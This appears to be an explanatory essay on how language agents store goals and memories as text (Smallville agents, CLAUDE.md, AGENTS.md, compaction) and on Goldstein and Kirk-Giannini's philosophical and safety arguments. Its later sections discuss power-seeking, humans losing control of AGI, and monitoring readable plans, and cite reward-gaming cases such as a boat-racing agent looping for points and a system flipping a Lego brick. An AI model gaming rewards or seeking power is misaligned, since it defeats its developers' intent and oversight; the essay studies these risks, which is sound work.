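# Reading beliefs and goals from the text memory of language agents

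## How a language agent keeps its goals and beliefs as text

A language agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a language model to observe, remember, plan and act, and that stores its goals and memories as plain prose in text files. Anyone with access to the files can read, for example, that the agent has the goal of organising a party, that it met a neighbour on Tuesday, and that it plans to decorate the café at four.

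The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents lower the risk of humans disastrously losing control of an advanced AI system, because people can state the agents' goals in words and read their plans. Critics reply that the sentences an agent stores may not cause its actions, and that the underlying language model is still opaque. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly exactly which sentences the agent stores, who or what writes them, and which of them the model receives when it produces an action.

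### The model and the code around it

A language model is an artificial neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers inside the network. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's output scores well on a mathematical function that the developers have chosen. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. No single weight stands for a fact or a goal. One unit of a network may respond to two unrelated things, such as dogs and cars, which is part of why nobody can simply look at the weights and tell what the network has learned.

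A prompt is the text a model receives on a given occasion. It may contain a question, instructions, a document or the record of an earlier conversation, up to a maximum length called the context window.

Using a trained model does not change its weights, so nothing from one request stays in the model for the next. OpenAI's programming guide *Conversation state* calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the programmer has to send the earlier lines again with the new request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise tells programmers to send the full conversation history each time. A chatbot seems to remember what its user typed earlier because a program has put those words back into the prompt. OpenAI also lets a programmer send only the newest message with an identifier for the earlier ones, in which case OpenAI's servers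 keep track of the earlier messages.

A language model alone cannot form memories or carry out a long-term plan, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing*. They compare the model inside a language agent to a cerebral cortex that does most of the cognitive processing. The rest of the agent is its scaffold, the ordinary code around the model. In each cycle, the scaffold collects a description of the current situation, selects some of its stored sentences, combines them with the description into a prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. It then carries out the action named in the reply, records what happened, and starts again.

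### Inside the agents of Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take their main example from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes Smallville, a simulated town resembling the game The Sims. Each of its 25 inhabitants is a language agent that runs on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT from that year.

Each agent starts from a one-paragraph backstory that the researchers wrote by hand. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper with a wife, a son and several neighbours. The scaffold splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory. Some phrases look like beliefs (John thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man) and others look like goals (he is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication). Both go into one list in the same form, without labels.

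Each agent has a memory stream, which is a list of text entries. As the simulation runs, the game server sends each agent a description of the people and objects within its visual range, and the scaffold adds these observations to the agent's stream as sentences, such as "The refrigerator is empty." Each entry includes the time it was created and the time the scaffold last used it.

When the scaffold creates an entry, it also has the underlying model rate the entry's importance. The prompt describes a scale from 1, for something purely mundane like brushing one's teeth, to 10, for something as poignant as a break-up, and the model replies with a whole number. It rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

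The stream soon grows too long for the prompt, and Park and colleagues argue that the full stream would distract the model even if it fit. The scaffold therefore selects which memories to include by scoring each one against the current situation on three measures.

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. At that rate it takes just under six days to fall by half.
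- Importance is the 1-to-10 rating.
- Relevance measures closeness of meaning. The scaffold turns the text of each memory into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar content, and does the same for a query describing the situation. Relevance is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which approaches 1 as they come to point in the same direction.

The scaffold then rescales each measure across the memories, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the results:

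$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Park and colleagues set all three multipliers $\alpha$ to 1, so scores lie between 0 and 3. The top-ranked memories that fit go into the prompt. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

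To see what the selection does, suppose an agent called Rosa has to decide what to bake for a street party this afternoon, and only two of its three memories fit in the prompt.

| Stored sentence | Recency (hours since last use → rescaled) | Importance (rating → rescaled) | Relevance (cosine → rescaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa promised to bring a cake to the street party | 2 → 0.99 | 5 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.59 |
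| Rosa bought a bag of walnuts | 1 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Omar next door cannot eat nuts | 300 → 0.00 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first two sentences go into the prompt, and a walnut cake is a sensible reply to them. The sentence about Omar has the highest importance rating of the three, but it stays in the file. A person inspecting Rosa's memory would find it there and might well conclude that Rosa knows about the allergy. But it doesn't affect the model's reply at this step, because it is in neither the model's weights nor its prompt.

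If Omar had instead knocked on the door and asked for something to eat, the query would have been about him. Suppose the three cosine similarities were then 0.60, 0.50 and 0.85. The scores would be 1.88, 1.00 and 2.00, and the sentence about Omar would come first. So a sentence can stay unchanged in the file and affect one decision but not the next. Recency makes this somewhat worse over time because it is measured from the last retrieval, so a memory's recency score keeps falling until the scaffold retrieves it again.

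Some of the most belief-like sentences in the stream are the model's own generalisations rather than records of anything observed in Smallville. They come from a process that Park and colleagues call reflection, which the scaffold starts when the importance ratings of an agent's latest observations add up to more than 150. This happened about two or three times a game day. The scaffold gives the underlying model the 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that those memories could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then has the model draw five insights from them and cite the entries behind each. One insight for an agent called Klaus Mueller was that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The scaffold stores these insights in the stream with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections can build on earlier ones.

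The scaffold generates plans in a similar way. Each day it gives the model a prompt containing the agent's name, traits, recent activities and a summary of the previous day, ending with "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes: 1)". The model continues the list with five to eight items. Further calls split these into hour-long blocks and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, so an afternoon of composing music comes to include a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. Without a plan, the agent's behaviour quickly becomes incoherent. A model given only Klaus's background and the time of day sends him to lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The scaffold also stores the plan in the memory stream, where it is ranked against the other entries for retrieval.

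At every time step, the scaffold checks whether the agent should carry on or react to something new. When John Lin sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the scaffold retrieves memories about Eddy and his walks from the stream, has the model summarise them, and puts the summary into a prompt asking whether John should react. The prompt opens with a paragraph on John's overall goals and disposition, which the system regenerates as the simulation goes on. These prompts therefore give the model a summary of the agent's goals, which may not use the backstory's wording. The model's reply suggests that John ask Eddy about his music, and the scaffold revises John's plan from that moment on.

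In the last step, the scaffold turns the model's output, a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", into movement. It prompts the model to choose a building, then a room, then an object, and ordinary path-finding code moves the character there. If the action involves an object, another call to the model returns the object's new state, so a coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby agents observe the change, and the scaffold adds a sentence about it to their memory streams.

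### Predicting people by what they believe and want

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this architecture familiar from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting action by beliefs and desires. Suppose Maya wants milk for breakfast and believes that the corner shop closes at six. At half past five, her flatmate can predict that she will soon go out. The flatmate would have little reason to expect this if Maya believed the shop stayed open until nine, and no reason if she no longer wanted milk. The prediction needs both the belief and the desire. The shop's actual closing time hardly matters, since even if it closed at five, Maya will still walk there and find the door locked. Some philosophers build this link between belief and desire into their definitions. Robert Stalnaker, for example, describes a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring about what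 one wants if one's beliefs were true.

Similarly, an agent in Smallville named Isabella began with a written intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Her memory stream filled up with sentences about whom she had met and where, and the scaffold used both the intention and these sentences when it had the model plan her day. Someone who read this text could have guessed that she would invite the customers at her café, and she did. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the scaffold gives the stored sentences their functional roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause, because it specifies how the model processes them to choose an action.

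Storing beliefs as text may not amount to having them. Park and colleagues describe their statements about agents doing things as shorthand, compare the agents to animated Disney characters, and say they are not claiming that the agents have genuine agency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more sympathetic to the idea that the agents have real beliefs and desires, but their safety argument relies only on the agents behaving as though they do.

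### A goal in a file and a goal in the weights

The older way to give an AI system a goal is through training. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a function that assigns numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. The developer never states the goal in words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. In a 2022 experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys in environments with many chests and few keys. When it was moved to an environment with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In both cases, the developers found out what the system had learned by watching its behavior.

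To give a language agent a goal, the developer would write a sentence such as "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and store it. Anyone can read this goal, and changing it means editing the text, whereas changing a trained goal would require more training. In Smallville, users could also change an agent's goal during play. When a user, typing as John's "inner voice", said that he was going to run against Sam in the local election, the John agent joined the race and told his wife and son.

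A sentence in a file affects an agent's behaviour only when the underlying model interprets it. The model relies on its weights to recognise that flipping a brick does not count as stacking it, and those weights come from training that often includes rewards for human approval. A language agent therefore depends on a network that people mostly cannot read to turn its readable goal into behaviour. Since the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, it can carry what it learns from one day to the next only as stored text.

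### How agents store memory in 2026

The agents now in wide use differ a good deal from the inhabitants of Smallville. Coding agents, which read, write and run software for a programmer, are a well-documented example. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex describes several forms of persistent text.

The simplest way to keep goals and beliefs as text is an instruction file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session with an empty context window, then loads files named CLAUDE.md. A user, project team or organisation writes these files, which contain instructions such as "Run `npm test` before committing". Claude Code joins all the files that apply and puts them into the prompt as a user message. Anthropic describes the result as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will comply,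 especially where instructions are vague. If two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably. To block an action regardless of the model's output, a programmer has to use a hook, which is code that the scaffold runs at a fixed point.

Codex does much the same with files named AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex collects at most one per directory from the project's root down to the current folder, joins them in that order, and stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default.

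Some agents also write notes for themselves. By default, Claude Code keeps a folder for each project in which the model records build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file called MEMORY.md, whichever is less, load at the start of every session. More detailed notes go into separate topic files, which the model opens when it decides it needs them. Smallville's agents select memories with a formula instead, but Omar's allergy could be left out just as easily here if it were recorded on line 201 of the index. The files are plain text that users can read, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Memory tool* offers a similar arrangement to programmers building other agents. It gives Claude a directory that persists between sessions, in which it can create, read, update and delete files.

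*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* lists CLAUDE.md-style files among designs in which an agent manages its own memory. Anthropic, however, intends CLAUDE.md mainly for people to write, so the description better fits the notes that the agent writes.

OpenAI is more cautious about Codex's notes. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a thread has been idle for a while, then converts useful parts of it into local files in the background. Users may inspect these files, but OpenAI calls them "generated state" and advises against relying on hand edits to control the agent. It recommends putting rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md.

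The third form is the summary that lets a long session continue past the limit of the context window. Both companies call this summarizing step compaction. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary on the server that replaces the older turns of a conversation. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word, and can replace the default summary instructions when the summary drops something that a later turn needs. In Claude Code, the CLAUDE.md file at the root of a project survives compaction because the program rereads it from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

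OpenAI's version of compaction may leave nothing readable in the agent's files. It gives developers an item that "carries forward key prior state and reasoning" into the next stretch of work, but the item is encrypted, and OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers who write their own summariser get an ordinary message instead.

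## The case that stored text shows what an agent believes and wants

Whether Isabella, the Smallville agent with a written intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, really wanted to hold one depends on what it is to want something, and philosophers disagree about that. Without trying to settle the disagreement, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the main theories of belief and desire, roughly in order of how much each requires of a believer's inner workings. They argue that agents like Isabella have beliefs and desires on almost all of these theories. Someone unsure which theory is right could therefore still conclude that such agents probably have beliefs and desires.

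Their argument concerns agents built much like those in Smallville. They list others, such as AutoGPT and the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager, but warn that these have different architectures, which may matter.

### A sentence for each belief and desire

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an agent's believing that P, where P is any statement, such as "the refrigerator is empty", is the presence in its memory stream of a declarative sentence with P as its content. They argue that the best candidate for its desiring that P is the presence there of a sentence with the content "You desire that P". They say that each agent's initial description contains sentences about what it desires.

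John Lin's description, as Park and colleagues print it, is in the third person and presents his goals as facts about him. It does not use the wording "You desire that P", so that phrase has to describe what a sentence means and not its exact words.

This leaves an ambiguity, because a sentence about a desire is also a declarative sentence. If the agent Isabella stores "Isabella wants to hold a party", she believes that she wants to hold one by the rule for beliefs, and she does want to by the rule for desires. In people, one can be true without the other. A student may sincerely believe that he wants to be a doctor when he mostly wants to please his parents.

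Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of the role that the agent's architecture gives it. They follow theorists of the human mind, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who separate the content of a mental representation from its functional role. Someone who believes that she is eating and someone who desires to be eating both have a representation with the content *I am eating*. The desire may lead someone to go to the kitchen, while the belief gives no reason to go there.

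The scaffold in Smallville only partly separates goals from facts. It stores both in one unlabelled list, so the underlying model often has to tell them apart by reading them.

The proposal also treats belief and desire as all or nothing. Decision theorists use probabilities to represent how firmly someone holds a belief, and numbers called utilities to represent how strongly they desire something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they know of no work that adapts language agents to reason with probabilities and utilities. They suggest that the scaffold could have the underlying model attach a probability to each stored sentence, much as it attaches importance ratings in Smallville. The importance ratings cannot serve as probabilities, since an agent may be certain of something trivial.

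### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a set of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one even if those circumstances never arise, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Some of these tendencies are behavioural, and others are cognitive, meaning tendencies to form further mental states. For example, someone who believes that the party starts at five will tend to infer at six that it has already started. Some dispositionalists add tendencies to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory wide if it includes conscious experience and narrow if it doesn't. The narrow kind is so popular that Timothy Schroeder, who rejects it, calls it the standard theory of desire.

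Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, someone believes that P if she is inclined to act in ways that would generally get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus, who also holds the narrow view, defines believing something as being disposed, given one's desires, needs and circumstances, to act as if it were so.

Because the notions of belief and desire depend on each other, a single action is never enough to identify both. Suppose Isabella tells a customer to come at five. She may want him at the party and believe that it starts at five. Or she may want him to miss it and believe that it starts at eight. He would then find an empty café and go home. An observer can rule out the unfriendly explanation only by looking at her other tendencies, such as whether she is ready to greet him at five. A dispositionalist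 therefore has to ask whether an agent, judged by its behaviour as a whole, acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

Isabella's behaviour fits that description reasonably well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say she met every resident of Smallville, invited them all to her party and asked what activities they would like. Park and colleagues, who ran the simulation, give a more modest account, in which she invited friends and customers when she saw them, spent the afternoon of 13 February decorating, and got her friend Maria to help. Maria invited Klaus, on whom she had a crush, and five agents turned up at five the next day. The user had specified only Isabella's intention to hold the party and Maria's crush. Even in this account, Isabella acted much like someone who wanted a party and knew who her customers were.

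Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, hold that a desire also directs the attention of whoever has it. Smallville's agents have something similar, because the scaffold gives the model an agent's goals when the model decides whether the agent should react to a new observation.

Narrow dispositionalism is easy to satisfy, which limits what it can show about stored text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. The agent that learned to open chests and then went on collecting useless keys would, on such a theory, have wanted keys, though that desire was not written anywhere a person could read it. A text memory gives people a place to look for an agent's desires, but they could find the wrong ones there.

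Rosa is a harder case. She would act on Omar's nut allergy if he knocked on her door, but she ignores it when she plans a cake. Marcus's definition ties belief to certain circumstances, so whether she believes he is allergic depends largely on which circumstances count. People can be inconsistent in the same way. A man may know his wife's birthday and give it correctly when asked, yet book a business trip for that day.

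Another difficulty is that being disposed to do something may not be enough for wanting to do it. Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw turned off, without seeing any point in it. Chris Heathwood distinguishes such bare dispositions from genuine attraction, and holds that only attraction matters to how well someone's life goes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition comes from reasoning towards its basic goals. Isabella's inviting people would qualify, since it came from planning for the party. The agents' overly formal speech would not qualify if, as Park and colleagues think, they inherited it from the underlying model.

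### What an interpreter could make of it

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defend interpretationism, the view that a creature has beliefs and desires if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour as rational given those beliefs and desires. Davidson imagined an interpreter who at first knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes, and who has to work out both together from what the speaker says and does. He held that, in this way, a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what the speaker means and believes. Dennett counts anything as a believer, "in the fullest sense of the word", if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it acts rationally on what it believes and wants.

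An observer who did not know about the party would see Isabella hold a long series of seemingly unrelated conversations and would have trouble explaining why she put up decorations. Her goal of throwing a party explains both, which is why Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think she qualifies as having beliefs and desires. Park and colleagues also gathered verbal evidence by interviewing their agents in ordinary English to test whether they could remember, plan and stay in character. The most common errors were failing to retrieve a relevant memory, embellishing a memory with made-up details, and overly formal speech. An agent that invents details about its past gives an interpreter conflicting evidence about what it believes, though people embellish their memories too.

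Interpretationists have to avoid attributing beliefs and desires to too many things. A thermometer's behaviour is easy to predict by supposing that it wants to show the temperature and believes it is 20 degrees. Some interpretationists accept that good prediction is enough, a view William Child calls pure interpretationism. Others add background conditions. Dennett's condition is that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails this condition because the expansion of mercury fully explains its behaviour. The rival explanation of Isabella's behaviour is the arithmetic of a neural network, and nobody could use that arithmetic to predict that she would invite her customers.

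Like Stalnaker and Marcus, Davidson and Dennett do not think an agent needs any particular inner structure to have beliefs and desires. An interpreter who never opened Isabella's files could still learn what she wants by watching and talking to her.

### Whether a believer has to feel anything

Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. Someone who believes that the party is at five tends to say so, to infer that the decorations must be up by then, and to feel surprise on arriving at an empty café. If language agents have no conscious experience, they lack the last of these dispositions. Schwitzgebel treats anything with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline case, so on his theory an unconscious Isabella would not clearly have or lack beliefs.

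The hedonic theory of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini trace to John Stuart Mill and Galen Strawson, is stricter. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case. An agent that cannot feel pleasure could not then have desires, even if it organised a party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories of belief and desire are right to leave experience out. They find it conceivable that someone might act from duty alone, as Immanuel Kant described, moved by a desire that brings her no pleasure. They also imagine humanity meeting an advanced alien species, where people could plausibly come to know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether they were conscious. The alien case is stronger because it appeals to how people would actually attribute beliefs. Schwitzgebel could reply that people would be assuming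 the aliens were conscious, and that someone who became convinced they weren't might start to hesitate.

They add that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has not argued that a theory that includes experience explains more than a narrow one. Narrow theories that include cognitive dispositions can already deal with the familiar objection that defining belief by behaviour alone ignores people who believe something without showing it.

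In *A Case for AI Consciousness* they also question whether the agents lack consciousness. They apply global workspace theory, a leading scientific account on which the mind contains many specialised modules that compete to get information into one shared workspace. Information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it back to the modules. Smallville's memory stream holds representations and connects to perception and action, and the retrieval formula works as a kind of bottleneck. They conclude that existing language agents come close to meeting the theory's conditions and would fully meet them with simple design changes.

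This would remove Schwitzgebel's obstacle only if global workspace theory is true, and only on their permissive version of it. For example, they drop the requirement that the workspace have a small capacity, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious. This argument relies on intuition about an imaginary case, and people who think consciousness depends on biology will not share its starting point.

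### When the sentence itself has to do the work

Representationalists hold that a belief is something inside the believer. To believe that P is to have an internal representation with the content P and the right causal powers. Schwitzgebel, though not one of them, has estimated that probably most philosophers of mind hold some form of this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a version by Fodor, who held that a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if it describes states that meet three conditions:

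1. The states are semantically evaluable, meaning that they have a content that the world can match or fail to match. A belief can be true or false, and events can fulfil or frustrate a desire.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe that an action will get it, tend to perform the action unless something else matters more.

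Isabella's stored sentences clearly have contents, since they are in English. On the second condition, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that the presence of a sentence in an agent's memory plays a direct causal role in the agent's behaviour. That is true of the sentences the scaffold retrieves and sends to the model. For the third condition, they argue that people can reason about what an agent will do from what it believes and wants. A design could meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, without a stored plan, Klaus would go to lunch three times in an hour.

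Fodor also defended the language of thought hypothesis, on which thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the mind. Its main attraction is that it explains why people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Maria likes Klaus can also think that Klaus likes Maria, and on this hypothesis both thoughts combine the same three symbols in a different order. In people, these symbols are hypothetical, and nobody has found one in a brain and read it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the question is simpler for language agents. The states that meet Fodor's conditions are sentences in a text file, so "their language of thought is English!"

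The claim that these agents have a language of thought is about the states they store. Between the prompt and the reply, the underlying model works with long lists of numbers, and whether anything in those numbers resembles a sentence is a separate question. The agent therefore has a language of thought for what it remembers and plans, but the process that takes it from one thought to the next is uninterpreted. Fodor wanted the operations to depend on the form of the symbols, which is difficult to check when they happen inside a neural network.

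### Two ways to define a mental role

Functionalists define a mental state by its role in a larger system, so which systems have mental states depends on how that role is specified. Hilary Putnam, for example, identified a creature's mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves from state to state according to its input. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that this view is close to narrow dispositionalism and so allows that artificial systems could have beliefs.

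David Lewis took the roles from common sense. His method starts by collecting the platitudes that everyone accepts about beliefs and desires. One might be that hearing about a party at five usually makes people believe that there is a party at five, and that people who believe this and desire to attend usually set off before then. Lewis then replaced each mental term with a variable, here $x$ for the belief and $y$ for the desire, and wrote

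$$\exists x\,\exists y\; T(x, y)$$

which means that there are states $x$ and $y$ of which the platitudes $T$ are true. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. It contains no psychological words for beliefs or desires, only causes, effects and variables. Whichever states make it true are the belief and the desire, and they may be patterns of neurons in a person and something else in another creature.

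In a Smallville guest, a stored record of the invitation could fill the role of $x$. Observing the invitation causes the scaffold to write the record, and the record leads the model to include the party in the guest's plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, because the designers made the stored sentences work in line with everyday psychology, Lewis's theory implies almost directly that language agents have beliefs and desires. Of the theories they discuss, Lewis's fits the design of a language agent most closely.

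The argument may fail for psychofunctionalists, who take the roles from the science of human cognition. Suppose psychologists found that each new thing a person learns automatically adjusts the strength of related beliefs. A sentence in a text file stays the same until a program changes it, so on a psychofunctionalist theory it might not be a belief, even if Isabella gave every outward sign of holding it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to grant beliefs to such agents. They cite the philosopher Ned Block's discussion of the charge that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic because it denies minds to anything that doesn't work internally as humans do. The disagreement is about whether "belief" is a common-sense notion that many kinds of thing could satisfy, or a name for something in human heads whose nature science has to discover.

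Desire raises a similar problem. Schroeder connects desires with reward-based learning, in which outcomes that turn out better than expected change what a creature goes for, whereas Isabella has her desire because somebody typed it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention two open questions: whether desires must be related to reward learning in ways that language agents cannot imitate, and whether such agents can respond to reasons.

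### If the sentence were idle

To see which theories need the stored sentence, imagine two versions of Isabella that behave the same way in every situation. In the first, the scaffold puts the sentence about the party into her prompts, and her plans follow from it. In the second, the sentence is in the file, but the scaffold never retrieves it. She organises the party anyway, because training happened to make the underlying model plan parties for any café worker in February.

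| Theory | Isabella whose prompts include the sentence | Isabella whose sentence stays unused |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker, Marcus) | Wants the party | Wants the party |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | Wants the party | Wants the party |
| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | Borderline, unless she is conscious | Borderline, unless she is conscious |
| Representationalism (Fodor) | Wants the party, and the sentence is her desire | The sentence is not a desire. She wants the party only if another inner representation does the causing |
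| Common-sense functionalism (Lewis) | Wants the party, and the sentence fills the role | Wants the party only if some other state fills the role |
| Psychofunctionalism | Depends on how closely her workings match a human's | Depends on how closely her workings match a human's |

On Fodor's and Lewis's theories, the two agents differ in what the sentence does. On the behavioural theories they are alike, and the sentence is useful only as evidence. Having the sentence in the file is not enough for an agent to have the intention on any of these theories. An inspector who reads the intention in the second Isabella's file and concludes that she wants a party would be correct on several of the theories, but only by luck, because the file would have looked the same if the model's habit had been to plan funerals.

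### Puppets, characters and companies

Theories this generous may attribute beliefs to things that few people would accept as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a novelist who gives each of her characters a full set of beliefs and desires, then works out step by step what each would do and how their world would change. Her procedure is a kind of simulation, and a simulated thing can have internal states with functional roles, as a program has a setting that fixes its font size. A person placed inside a simulation also wouldn't seem to lose her beliefs just because her surroundings were not real. Together, these points suggest that the characters in the novel have beliefs, which sounds absurd.

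Their solution starts from the example of a marionette. A puppet could behave in as complicated a way as any theory of behaviour might require, yet hardly anyone would say it has beliefs. They suggest this is because any explanation of what the puppet does involves the puppeteer's mental states about its behaviour. A system really has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour has an explanation that does not involve somebody else's mental states about that behaviour. This condition excludes the characters in the novel and also corporations. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of the lawyer's beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

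Isabella passes the test with respect to her programmers, since none of them decided that she would talk to a given customer. It is harder to say whether she passes with respect to the underlying model. When the scaffold prompts the model to say whether John Lin should react to seeing his son in the garden, its task is rather like the novelist's. If the model had beliefs about what John will do, those beliefs would help explain his behaviour, and John would be a marionette. The result therefore depends on whether the model has mental states of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model outside an agent has desires stable enough to count as an agent. But the test concerns mental states of any kind, and a model might have beliefs without being an agent. In a paper on whether ChatGPT has a mind, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether a model has internal representations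 and whether it has dispositions to act, and describe the data as "not decisive".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a scale of behavioural complexity that runs from inanimate objects and microbes to adult humans. They place earthworms and self-driving cars well short of the human end, and language agents very close to it. That was generous to agents that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, and it gave more weight to the range of what the agents did than to how reliably they did it.

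### Having beliefs and acting as though one had them

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories language agents really have beliefs and desires. They need this claim because they go on to ask whether an agent's life can go well or badly. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, they claim only that the agents function as though they had beliefs and desires, and they add in a footnote that none of their arguments there requires "bona fide mental states". This weaker claim is enough for their safety argument because people can predict what an agent will do from any pattern that its behaviour follows.

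For Dennett, the two claims are almost the same. If treating Isabella as someone who wants a party predicts her behaviour well, and better than any rival explanation does, then she wants a party. Psychofunctionalists, and those who think belief requires consciousness, could accept every prediction and still deny that she believes anything. Proving them right would weaken the case for the agents' wellbeing but would not affect the case for safety.

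The as-if claim is not weaker in every way. An agent might really have beliefs and desires, for instance in the weights of its underlying model, that differ from the ones in its file, and the file would then mislead readers. The file is useful for prediction only if the agent acts as though it had the particular beliefs and desires written there, which no general argument that agents have minds can establish.

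Goldstein has since sounded less sure about real belief. In *Does AI Have a Mind?* (HKU Bulletin, 2025), an article on his work at the University of Hong Kong, he is unsure whether today's AI models have beliefs and desires. The article lists coherence and the ability to change one's opinion as features of belief that AI still lacks, partly because models usually stop learning once they are in use. It adds that this may be changing as developers give models more memory, and a language agent's files are one such memory. An agent that stores "the café closes at six" and then a correction has changed its opinion in the as-if sense if it then acts on the correction. An experimenter can check this by editing the stored sentence and watching what the agent does next.

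## The case that readable goals and plans lower the risk

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an agent that can make complex long-term plans and pursue them effectively towards a wide range of goals. They ask how likely a misalignment catastrophe is, meaning that humans lose control of an AGI with results bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. They set aside malicious actor catastrophes, in which people deliberately use an AGI to cause the disaster.

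Much of the debate is about power-seeking, which means that an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways that nobody intended. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People give a language agent its goal in ordinary words, so developers do not have to express the goal as a reward function, where they often make mistakes.
2. The underlying model applies those words sensibly in new situations, so the agent seldom ends up pursuing something that nobody intended.
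3. A language agent's files contain its goals and plans in plain language, so people or weaker AI systems can find a dangerous plan and stop the agent.
4. If people can build AGI at all, they can build it as a language agent, and they probably will.
5. The probability of a misalignment catastrophe depends on how hard it is to build AGI that does not seek power, how often AGI systems meet situations that set off power-seeking, and how far the power-seeking goes before someone stops it.
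6. So language agents make a misalignment catastrophe much less likely.

### Giving the goal in words

Developers who train a system with rewards can easily reward the wrong thing, as with the Lego system that learned to flip a brick. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described another case in 2016, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players see at once that the point is to race around the track, but the agent was rewarded for its score, which rose whenever the boat hit a target along the way. It learned to loop in a small lagoon, hitting targets over and over, instead of finishing the race.

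The targets were meant to help the agent learn. If an agent gets a reward only for winning, it may play many games without learning which of its moves helped. Developers therefore also reward steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. But the learning algorithm receives only the reward numbers, which don't show which rewarded events are steps and which one is the goal.

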